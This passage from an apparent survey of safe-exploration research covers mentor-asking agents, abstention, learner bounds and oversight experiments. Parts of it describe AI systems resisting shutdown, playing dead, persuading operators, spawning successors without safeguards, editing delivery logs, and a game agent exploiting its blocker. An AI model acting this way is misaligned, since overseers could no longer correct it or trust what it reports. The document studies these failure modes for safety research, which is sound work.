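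Other recent work looks for substitutes for the mentor. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes algorithms that learn the best policy in a finite multichain MDP, given its transition graph, which records the states each action can lead to. At the junction, the graph would show no way back from the foot of the stairs. In Heaven or Hell, it would show that both choices are final, but not which one is good.

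*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the robot sees a situation and either carries out its usual routine or abstains for a reward of 0. The routine's reward is at most 1 and has no lower bound. The routine is worthwhile in ordinary conditions, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. The situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the robot's actions do not affect them.

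Liaw and Plaut show that an agent in this setting cannot simply begin by trying the routine. If very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance from ordinary conditions is infinite, one automatic attempt at the first step can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that caution sometimes cannot help. Suppose every situation in a run of T steps is at distance T, and the routine gives a reward of either 1 everywhere or 1 − L · T at that distance. With L at 1 and T at 1,000, a single attempt loses 999 in the second case, while never trying forgoes 1,000 in the first. If both cases are equally likely, the agent's expected loss is about 500 whatever it does.

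Their algorithm therefore experiments only within a distance of ln T from ordinary conditions. It divides this region into small cubes and uses the routine in each until the evidence shows that it does harm there. Outside the region, it always abstains. An experiment in a run of a million steps costs at most about 14 · L, which is bad but affordable. Up to logarithms, the regret grows at most as

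T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T · (probability of a situation farther away than ln T)

The second term is the reward the agent may miss by never acting in unfamiliar situations. It is sublinear for any fixed distribution, though sometimes only barely.

The agent manages without a mentor because it knows L, so it can work out how much reward an experiment could lose before trying it. It must also be able to continue after every error. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but is negligible in a run of a billion, whereas a robot stuck at the foot of the stairs keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. Liaw and Plaut leave such traps to future work.

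## How often the agent has to ask

An agent that uses the distance test needs to know a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such limit, an agent that asks rarely cannot guarantee its survival. If the mentor's policy can be any policy that satisfies local generalization, and the agent's number of questions is sublinear in T, then in the worst case the agent's chance of surviving the run goes to zero as T grows, even though the mentor is certain to survive. In this theorem, regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's, so it goes to 1, its maximum.

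The result holds even when the inputs are independent random points between 0 and 1 rather than hostile ones, and even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

### How small risks add up to a catastrophe

The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action carries no risk, and the wrong action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises towards the middle by L per unit of distance. Since both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the right action in any other section.

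Suppose the run has a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 100 questions. With 10,000 sections, the wrong action has a risk of 0.00005 in the middle of a section and 0.000025 on average. The agent can learn the right action in at most 100 sections. In the other 9,900 it has to guess, so it acts wrongly on about 495,000 steps. The risks add up to 495,000 × 0.000025, or about 12.4, so the chance of survival is e^(−12.4), or about four in a million.

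The argument needs the right number of sections. With a million sections, the wrong action would be so mild that even an agent that always chose it would survive with a probability of at least e^(−1/2), or 61%. With 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each and make almost no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues use the square root of T times the number of questions, which is 10,000 in this example. The risks then add up to roughly

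(L/8) · √(T / number of questions)

If the number of questions is sublinear, this total grows without limit. The agent can keep it bounded only by asking on a fixed share of all steps.

The coin tosses are only a proof device. If the agent almost always fails when the right actions are chosen at random, it must almost always fail for at least one particular arrangement of them.

The delivery robot would be in this position if its mentor took the ramp at 5.001°, the lift at 5.002° and the ramp again at 5.003°, with no pattern to the changes. The VC dimension of such policies equals the number of sections, so it grows with T. In the earlier example with one secret section, the mentor's policy was very simple, but local generalization failed. Together, the two results show that neither a simple policy class nor local generalization is enough on its own.

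A prior doesn't remove the difficulty either. There are 2^10,000 ways to assign right actions to 10,000 sections. If the cautious imitator considered them all equally probable, the true one would have a prior probability of 2^(−10,000), and the bound on how many questions it asks would be too large to be useful.

### A learner that must never be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that can ask for an answer instead of guessing. At each step an adversary picks an input, and the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know" and then sees it. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than a small error. The learner has to keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, however long the run lasts.

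Li and colleagues designed this framework for exploration. An algorithm such as R-Max tracks which parts of its environment it has learned and explores the others in case they are rewarding. An asking agent needs to make the same distinction, but to decide when not to act on its own.

If a learner has a finite number N of hypotheses and receives answers without noise, it can use a simple method. It predicts only if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each answer it then receives eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. This method literally applies the rule "act only if no possible world makes this fatal" to a finite list.

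Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which evenings will end in a fight, but doesn't know who the two people are. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19, or 380, possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" on at most 379 evenings. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible group might have to say it about a million times.

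Noise increases the number of times the learner has to answer "I don't know". Suppose it has to estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, to within 0.01 and with 99% confidence. Under the bound that Li and colleagues give, this takes about 26,500 such answers, although the learner is estimating only one number.

Some classes are very easy for a learner that is allowed to make mistakes and almost impossible for one that isn't. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010). Suppose each parcel carries a 20-bit code, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible codes means "fragile". A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict "not fragile" until its first mistake reveals the code. A learner that isn't has to answer "I don't know" for every new code until it meets the fragile one, which may take 1,048,575 questions.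 Christiano's example of deviating models, each of which predicts disaster on a different decision, has the same structure.

More ordinary rules can require just as much asking. Suppose the mentor takes the ramp only if certain conditions hold, such as "dry", "lit" and "empty", and the robot has to learn which of 40 possible conditions matter. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes will make at most 41, while one that isn't may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

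### What a few mistakes buy

A question may eliminate only one hypothesis, whereas a learner that always predicts with the majority of its remaining hypotheses eliminates at least half of them with every mistake. Suppose there are 1,023 possible slopes and the mentor takes every ramp below some limit, so there are 1,024 hypotheses about the limit. If an adversary presents the slopes in increasing order, a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask about all 1,023. A learner that predicts with the majority never needs to ask and makes at most ten mistakes.

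Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner allowed one mistake needs at most about √(2N) questions for N hypotheses, or 45 in this example. A learner allowed two mistakes needs at most about 30.

They compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, a person has to try the floors in order, but with two, the person can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors just skipped. For 100 floors, this takes about 14 drops. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake by the learner. The learner follows the majority when the minority is small, because if the majority is wrong, only a few hypotheses remain.

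*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" learning as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. An agent that faces catastrophes is close to this case unless something limits the harm one mistake can do. The distance test limits that harm, so an agent that uses it can tolerate many mistakes and ask fewer questions.

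In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) determine the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions in a related problem. Ordinary inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert as many others as it likes, and the learner can't tell which are which. Mistakes count on every input, while abstentions count only on ordinary ones. Suppose the learner doesn't know the distribution and the adversary chooses its insertions before the run begins. For a class with VC dimension d and any α from 0 up to but not including 1, the learner can make about T^α mistakes and abstain about d · T^(1−α) times on average over T inputs. For some classes, no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

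In a million steps with d = 1, the learner could make about 1,000 mistakes and abstain 1,000 times, or make 100 mistakes and abstain 10,000 times. To keep its expected number of mistakes below a small constant, it may have to abstain on a fixed share of the ordinary inputs, however long the run lasts.

The trade-off between mistakes and abstentions is far better if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. With d at 1, it makes at most 48 mistakes in a million steps and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. This suggests that using records of a courier firm's past trips, which the agent with the distance test ignores, could spare the mentor many questions.

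However, Blanchard and colleagues count mistakes without weighing how harmful each one is. Their motivating example is a computer that guesses which branch of a program will run next, where a wrong guess only wastes some computation. Their lower bound is therefore a problem for an agent that can't survive any mistake, but it doesn't apply directly to one whose mistakes are nearly harmless.

### The asking rates compared

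The table gives each design's asking rate. The last column gives the result for a run of a million steps, leaving out all other factors and logarithms. "Finite-time" means the bound applies to a run of any given length, and "limit" means the asking rate goes to zero at an unknown speed. As before, n is the number of dimensions of the input, H is 1/(1 − γ), and S is the constant in the cautious imitator's bound.

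| Design | Questions in T steps | Type of result | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | probability of asking goes to 0 | limit | no figure |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | probability of asking goes to 0 | limit | no figure |
| Kosoy's agent with a soft-maximizer mentor | T^(2/3) | finite-time | 10,000 |
| Kosoy's agent with a sane mentor and a finite list | H^(1/4), with a small probability of more | finite-time | 32, if H is also 1,000,000 |
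| Golden Handcuffs, random stretches | T^(2/3) · ln T | finite-time | 10,000 |
| Golden Handcuffs, safety override | L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ) over the agent's whole life | finite-time | depends on L, γ and w_μ |
| Cautious imitator | S^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | finite-time | 10,000 |
| Distance test with Hedge | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | finite-time | 100,000 for n = 1; 720,000 for n = 10 |
| Distance test with any suitable learner | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | finite-time | 32,000 for n = 1; 530,000 for n = 10 |

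Maillard and colleagues' agent is not in the table because it requests simulations instead of a mentor's decisions. Plaut and colleagues note that the number of these requests can grow linearly with T in the worst case.

The designs rely on different assumptions, so the figures in the last column aren't a ranking. Kosoy's agent asks so little because its design assumes that the truth is on a short list of hypotheses, and a single answer can eliminate a whole hypothesis. With the distance test, the agent may have to ask separately in every region of the input space. In ten dimensions, the version with Hedge may ask on 72% of the first million steps. This share would fall to 10% only after 10⁴² steps, compared with a million steps in one dimension.

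Ebtekar and Cohen, crediting Cohen and Hutter, explain that the pessimistic agent has no rate because a Bayesian agent may become confident about its entire future extremely slowly. For example, its confidence that no reward will ever be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent becomes confident about the near future much sooner, and Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the safety override relies on this.

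That limit can still be very large. If L is 2²⁰, γ is 0.99 and the true world has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is

2²⁰ × 100 × 69.3 ≈ 7 billion deferrals.

This allows the agent to defer at every step in a run of a million steps, but at less than 1% of steps in a run of a trillion.

Leaving out the other factors can be misleading, as the same agent's random stretches show. If γ is 0.99, a stretch that begins near step 1,000,000 lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts alone for only about 100 steps before the next one. Mentors therefore still choose about 70% of the actions at that point, and their share doesn't fall to 10% until about step 50 billion.

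Except for this calculation, which follows directly from the agent's schedule, the figures are upper bounds, and the true number of questions can be far lower. In the travel-agent simulation, the cautious imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, while the theorem's upper bound was more than 10¹⁹.

### When there is nobody to ask

An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut's agent, for example, either carries out its usual routine or abstains for a reward of 0. They prove that one automatic attempt can have an infinite expected loss, even if the agent tries the routine only with some fixed probability or after a fixed number of steps. To avoid such a loss, the agent has to consider how unfamiliar its situation is before it acts. Standard algorithms for choosing between actions with unknown rewards don't do this, since they usually begin by trying every action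 once.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only within a distance of ln T from ordinary conditions, where T is the number of steps in the run. For 500,000 steps, this distance is about 13 units. For inputs on a line, the algorithm divides this region into about 2,100 short intervals and tracks the routine's average reward in each. It adds one allowance to this average for noise and another for differences within the interval. If the sum is below zero, the agent never uses the routine in that interval again.

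The number of attempts this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the average loss, so the agent gives up quickly where the routine does serious damage. Where the average loss is very close to zero, the agent may never give up, but the harm is then small.

The reward the agent misses by abstaining outside the region depends on how common extreme inputs are. Under a normal distribution with a variance of 5, fewer than one in 100 million inputs lie more than 13 units from the centre. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, almost 5% do. The agent would then abstain on about 24,000 of 500,000 steps without finding out whether the routine would have worked. Designers who know that the tails are heavy can choose a larger region, but the agent then loses more reward in its experiments.

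Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm in simulations with both distributions. In half of the tests the routine always earned 1, and in the other half it earned 1 minus the distance from the centre. Every observed reward included random noise with a variance of 1. They compared the algorithm with an agent that always used the routine, one that always abstained, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that explores without regard to danger. They ran each algorithm ten times per setting, for up to 500,000 steps per run.

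| | Normal inputs | Cauchy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine always earns 1 | both learning algorithms do well | both learning algorithms do well |
| Routine gets worse with distance | both learning algorithms do well | only the cautious algorithm does well |

With Cauchy inputs and a routine that gets worse with distance from the centre, UCB1 sometimes tried the routine in extremely unfamiliar situations and lost enormous amounts. The cautious algorithm learned where to act without taking that risk. With normal inputs, such situations were so rare that caution made little difference. The regret of the agent that always abstained grew steadily in every test, because it never collected the rewards near the centre.

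These tests illustrate the theory but are not strong evidence about real tasks. The inputs were artificial and one-dimensional, and the reward functions satisfied the algorithm's assumptions. Liaw and Plaut say rigorous experiments were beyond the paper's scope. They also found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a fair comparison.

Unlike asking, abstaining doesn't become rare. In the test with Cauchy inputs and a routine that gets worse with distance, half of all inputs lie more than one unit from the centre, where the routine's reward is negative, so even an agent that knew everything about the routine would keep abstaining on half of its steps. A mentor could have shown the agent a better action for these inputs, and the agent would eventually have stopped asking about them. An agent that abstains observes only a reward of 0, so it learns nothing about what it should have done.

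## What the mentor must be able to do

The theorems about agents that ask for help limit how many questions the agent asks, but they assume the mentor's answers are safe. How capable the mentor must be to give safe answers depends on the kind of help the agent requests.

### Four kinds of help

The smallest request is for a single action. Kosoy's agent lets the mentor choose for one step, then decides whether to ask again. This can interrupt the mentor halfway through a manoeuvre. If the mentor starts to turn the delivery robot around on a narrow ramp, the robot may take back control while it is sideways.

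In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the mentor takes over for one step at a time when the safety override triggers, but random takeovers last longer because some strategies bring a reward only at the end. For example, a mentor who fetches a trolley earns no reward for ten steps and then delivers three parcels at once. If the mentor could act for only one step at a time, the robot might never see the benefit.

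A human with a veto lets the agent choose its actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* with a grid where the goal gives a reward of 1 and a lava pit gives −200. If the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The agent isn't told that a human intervened, but the large penalty makes it less likely to try the move again.

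The fourth kind of help is a simulated run. In Abel and colleagues' version, a human watches the agent practise in a simulator and decides when it is ready for the real environment. Maillard and colleagues' agent instead requests simulations while it is at work.

### One safe action or every dangerous one

Suppose the robot has 50 possible actions, and ten of them are dangerous. A mentor who knows that waiting is safe can answer without judging the other 49. A human with a veto has to recognise all ten dangerous actions. If the human has an independent 5% chance of overlooking each one, the chance of overlooking at least one is about 40%. An agent that learns by trial will probably try an overlooked action eventually. Ebtekar and Cohen give this as an advantage of their design over a 2018 method by Saunders and colleagues, in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions.

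Abel and colleagues calculate how much a human must know to use a veto well. Suppose the human can estimate the value of every action to within β, and blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. The human never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high. Any action the human allows is at most 4β worse than the best, so if β is 0.05, it is at most 0.2 worse.

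Abel and colleagues state this limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action followed by the best possible play. An agent that repeatedly chooses the worst permitted action can lose more in total. Roughly correct estimates are enough to keep the agent out of a trap, where it would lose nearly everything, but they are needed for every action in every state the agent reaches.

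Vetoing an action is sometimes easier for a mentor than recommending one. A passenger who has never driven can see that a car is heading for a wall, but may not know how to steer it away. A human can also approve a good plan that they would never have thought of. Recommending an action is easier only when a safe one, such as waiting or stopping, is easy to find.

### States the mentor would never have reached

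An asking agent usually acts alone and calls the mentor partway through a task, so the mentor must be able to act safely in situations the agent has created. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the condition on the mentor applies after every possible history, including those the mentor would never have produced.

Kosoy acknowledged a difficulty with this in an online discussion of her research agenda. A mentor who works alone knows the plan, but one who takes over from the agent doesn't know the reasoning behind its actions and may be unable to continue, even if the agent has acted exactly as the mentor would have. For instance, the robot may be waiting outside the lift because a technician is working in the shaft, and a mentor who doesn't know this might send it in.

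Kosoy's agent can ask for help in situations its mentor has never faced. As long as the true hypothesis is on its list, the agent takes only actions that the mentor has some chance of taking, but this chance can be tiny. Suppose the mentor stacks another parcel on the robot with a probability of 10% at each stop. The chance that the mentor builds a stack of six by adding five parcels in a row is then one in 100,000. An agent that finds stacking profitable may build such a stack every day, and then ask for help from a mentor who has never steered one.

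Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem has a similar gap, because it assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe, even though each mentor has to deal with the consequences of actions that others chose. They say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors to meet this assumption. A mentor can take any precaution, including shutting the agent down, but shutting it down is safe only if the agent can stop without harm, which a parcel robot usually can but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't.

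### Mentors who tire, err or change their minds

The guarantees for the distance test assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but human mentors get tired and make mistakes.

An agent that asks for help less often is less exposed to its mentor's mistakes. Suppose a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions. If the mentor made every decision in a run of a million steps, a catastrophe would be almost certain. If the agent asks only 1,000 times and is otherwise safe, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%.

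However, the agent may learn from a mistake that did no harm. Suppose the mentor normally refuses ramps steeper than 8°, but absent-mindedly approves one of 14° and the robot climbs it safely. With a distance limit of 1°, the stored answer now permits ramps from 13° to 15° whenever the robot's learned policy proposes them. If the mistake came in reply to one of the random questions, it also counts against the policies that would have answered correctly. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, a mistake can likewise count as a precedent.

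Other designs, such as the cautious imitator and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, can represent an unreliable mentor, because their models of the mentor allow its choices to depend on chance and on the whole history. A mentor who approves a steep ramp one time in 1,000 after ten hours of work is following a fixed policy in this sense, so the agent can learn it. But the imitator would then copy the error too. A change in the mentor that no model on the agent's list describes would still violate the assumption.

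Kosoy has also suggested limiting how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the mentor's. Suppose the agent is never more than ten times as likely as the mentor to produce any given course of events. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe with a probability of one in 10,000, the agent would cause one with a probability of at most one in 1,000. The mentor could then be slightly unsafe, provided this factor stayed small over the whole run.

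### When the agent knows more than the mentor

A reader of Kosoy's agenda asked why anyone should expect there to be a mentor who never takes a catastrophic action and sometimes takes an optimal one. Such a mentor would apparently have to understand much of what the agent understands. The reader gave the example of an agent building a nuclear reactor with a mentor who knows nothing about reactors.

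Kosoy weakens the second requirement by replacing "optimal" with "good enough". The agent then has to match only the best policy made up of actions the mentor considers good enough. If the robot could save time by rewiring the lifts, but its mentor would never do this, the robot doesn't have to match policies that include the rewiring.

To meet the first requirement, Kosoy proposes a shared diary. The mentor writes down the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it, and the agent learns to do the same. Since the mentor would not build a reactor without reading an explanation of how it works, the agent wouldn't either. The diary would also help a mentor who takes over halfway through a plan.

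Rohin Shah objected that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips could build a complicated gadget without the mentor realising that it is a robot that can copy itself and turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that a sensible mentor would not build anything so strange without understanding it, so the agent would not build it either. But this works only if the mentor can tell that they don't understand the gadget. If it looks like an ordinary printer part, they may see no need for an explanation.

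The agent might also write a misleading explanation. It may use only explanations the mentor could have produced, and Kosoy expected this rule to give some protection. But she conceded that the agent could still collect every argument for a plan and leave out those against it. She hoped to strengthen the proposal with a form of debate. In this discussion, the diary remained an informal idea with no theorem to support it.

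Shah also asked whether the method makes an agent any safer than a human could by reviewing every action. Kosoy answered that the existing version is more or less a way to do such a review with less effort, provided the reviewer is conservative. If so, the method can't make the agent safe in situations that its mentor couldn't judge even with unlimited time.

### When someone has compromised the mentor

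Interference may also make a mentor's answers bad. Kosoy calls such situations corrupt states. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of sabotaging the channel that carries the human operator's data, manipulating the operator, and replacing the operator with someone else.

The agent may have a reason to bring about these states, because a false reward can be higher than the true one. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, traditional learning methods do badly when rewards may be corrupt, even under strong simplifying assumptions. Richer data, such as evidence from human behaviour, can sometimes help.

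Kosoy solves this by treating corruption as a trap. In each hypothesis, the agent replaces all the states labeled corrupt with a single state that has no exit and always gives a reward of 0. It then runs the usual algorithm.

Suppose the robot could edit the delivery log so that it shows a delivery at every step. Under one hypothesis, only the log matters, so editing it earns 1 forever. Under another, an edited log is corrupt, so editing it counts as 0 forever. Editing the log would not show which hypothesis is true, because the robot would record a reward of 1 either way, but the mentor's behaviour can. Under the first hypothesis, editing the log is the best action, so a sane mentor would do it with probability above ε. Under the second, the mentor would never do it. If ε is 0.1, the odds on the first hypothesis fall by at least a tenth each time the robot asks and the mentor leaves the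 log alone. From even odds, its probability drops below 10% after at most 21 such questions.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lists what this requires:

- The agent starts in an uncorrupted state.
- No action that the mentor might take in an uncorrupted state can lead to a corrupt one.
- There is always a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption.
- Any two hypotheses agree about the reward wherever both consider the state uncorrupted.

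*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier version of the design, requires an even more cautious mentor, who must behave as if the agent would follow the worst possible policy from the moment of corruption. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, because by then the agent may know enough to detect the corruption and continue safely without the mentor.

Shah agreed that the agent should never explore a state in which someone's brain has been scrambled to make them give high rewards, but objected that the agent needs the right hypotheses to recognise such states. Kosoy replied that a generally intelligent system already needs a very broad prior, and that forcing it to model the mentor as well should not make the choice of prior much harder. Shah doubted this because he expected many more hypotheses to support capable behaviour than to support behaviour that is both capable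 and safe. Kosoy agreed that the model is extremely simplified if corruption happens gradually. For example, an operator who slowly comes to trust the robot too much never crosses a clear line that the mentor-model could forbid.

### Does the agent gain from intervention?

An agent that pursues a goal will by default resist being shut down once it understands that it would achieve less of its goal afterward, as *utility indifference* explains. A mentor's takeover could give it a similar reason to resist if the mentor would earn less reward than the agent. If the mentor would earn more, the agent might cause trouble just to make the mentor take over.

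Ebtekar and Cohen's agent plans as if it would never yield to a mentor, so it has no direct motive to make the mentor take over or to disable the override. Suppose the mentor carries the parcels whenever the robot is stuck. A robot that took this into account might get stuck on purpose. The Golden Handcuffs robot would not, because its plan assumes that it would have to free itself. Its plan also gives no credit for disabling the override, because it already assumes that the mentor will never take over.

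Because of this false assumption, the robot may put a parcel down in front of a fire exit, planning to pick it up one step later. If a mentor takes over before then, the parcel may stay there.

Ebtekar and Cohen use the example of an agent with a shutdown button to illustrate a more serious problem. The designers program the agent to act only until someone presses the button, and to plan as if nobody ever will. The agent therefore has no reason to guard the button. But it may learn that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap a machine that kept moving after a press. It might then "play dead" when someone presses the button. Playing dead would reduce its rewards, so it might also try to persuade the operator not to press the button, or seek enough power to make the operator's reaction irrelevant.

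They expect, but have not proved, that their agent will be more robust, because a drop in its predicted value triggers the override without anyone having to press a button. A mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down. But the robot's world-models can still include the mentor as a person in the building, with habits the robot can predict and influence. If the operator gives higher rewards after hearing good news, the planning rule doesn't stop the robot from choosing what news to deliver. The safety theorem would cover this only if it involved a simple event that no mentor had caused before.

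The agent might also create a successor that lacks the safeguard. It could do this just because another program would deliver parcels faster, even with no wish to escape. Suppose the robot writes software that controls ten other robots. When the first robot's predicted value falls below −1, a mentor takes it over, but the other ten continue. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the mentor may be powerless to stop a successor. A large enough L would keep the agent from being the first to create one, if a short program could recognise the act. But if the mentors often write and run software, creating a successor may look like something they have already done.

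### Deference in the off-switch game

The agents described so far ask because their designers gave them a rule for asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that chooses to defer because it is unsure what a human wants. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. It tries to maximise the action's worth to the human, which only the human knows.

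Suppose the robot is considering a shortcut through a meeting room. It estimates a 70% chance that the shortcut is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Taking the shortcut has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the shortcut to a human who always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human allows it only when it is good. The robot therefore prefers to leave the off switch working.

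Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and gains whenever it is unsure whether its proposed action is good or bad. If the human pressed the off switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by deferring.

Human error weakens the robot's incentive to defer. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot prefers it if e is below 46%. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the shortcut is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot defers only if the human is wrong less than 2% of the time.

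For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the general result is

incentive to defer = σ² · s − |μ| · c

where s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its worth increases, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty raises the first term, provided the human's choices track what is good. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

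*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, when the human is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an underconfident robot is ineffective, while an overconfident one is hard to correct.

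The off-switch robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, whereas most asking agents are uncertain about where their actions lead or what the mentor would do. The agent in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is an exception because it also has to learn the reward from its mentor. The off-switch robot has to work out that deferring is worthwhile, while the asking agents follow a programmed rule without weighing its benefits. That rule doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its mentor, but it still depends on the mentor being good.

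### Deference that fades

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that uncertainty about human wishes gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer. In its example, an AI considers three goals equally likely to be right. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third.

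Suppose a compromise between these two goals would score 0.5 whichever is right. The humans know the right goal and would score 0.7 without the AI, so the AI should let them switch it off. But if the AI could score 1 once it knew the goal, it would do better to avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knew what they wanted, and then act. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

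Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognised the same limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can do better than one that follows their instructions literally.

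Designers cannot keep an AI deferring to humans by giving it uncertainty that it cannot resolve, as Arbital explains. The AI defers because it believes that human behaviour reflects the right goal, so it can always learn about that goal by watching humans. If their behaviour revealed nothing about the right goal, the AI would have no reason to defer and would instead pursue an average of the remaining goals as if it were certain of its goal.

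The argument assumes that the AI might learn the wrong goal. According to Arbital, an AI whose beliefs reliably converged to what people really value would not need to keep deferring. But the AI's initial beliefs might leave out the right goal, and then more evidence would make it confident in a wrong one.

Agents that ask for help face a version of this danger because they also defer less as they learn. Kosoy's agent can stop asking once it is confident in a false hypothesis, whereas novelty can still trigger Ebtekar and Cohen's override.

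## What tests of asking agents have shown

Few experiments run the algorithms that the theorems are about. The travel-agent simulation, the exploding bandit and the abstention simulations do, but on small artificial problems. Most tests use harder tasks, such as video games, robot arms and office software, but simpler rules for asking for help.

### A human who blocks dangerous moves

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested oversight by a human with a veto. An agent learned to play an Atari video game while a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours (the paper gives both 4 and 4.5), a "blocker", a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the rest of the run.

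Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain game events to count as catastrophes. All of them were easy to avert at the last moment, so the person didn't have to be good at the game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | none |
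| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | one per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

An earlier blocker for Road Runner had failed. An agent can earn extra points in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level. The blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which made deaths 20 times rarer but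 didn't eliminate them.

A reward-seeking agent tends to find the weak points of its safeguard because it tries many things and repeats whatever gets past the safeguard and earns a reward. The language-model agent that learned to answer with silence is another example.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing agents for catastrophic actions without blocking those actions, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Measurements in Pong suggested that the agents were forgetting what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agents in the theorems avoid this problem because they store every answer or update an exact posterior, which neural networks don't do.

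The human labour depends on how rare catastrophes are. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 frames, and the blocker needed 120 examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to find every dangerous ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They suggest letting the person stop watching until the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation, much as the distance test does, but warn that such a rule must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

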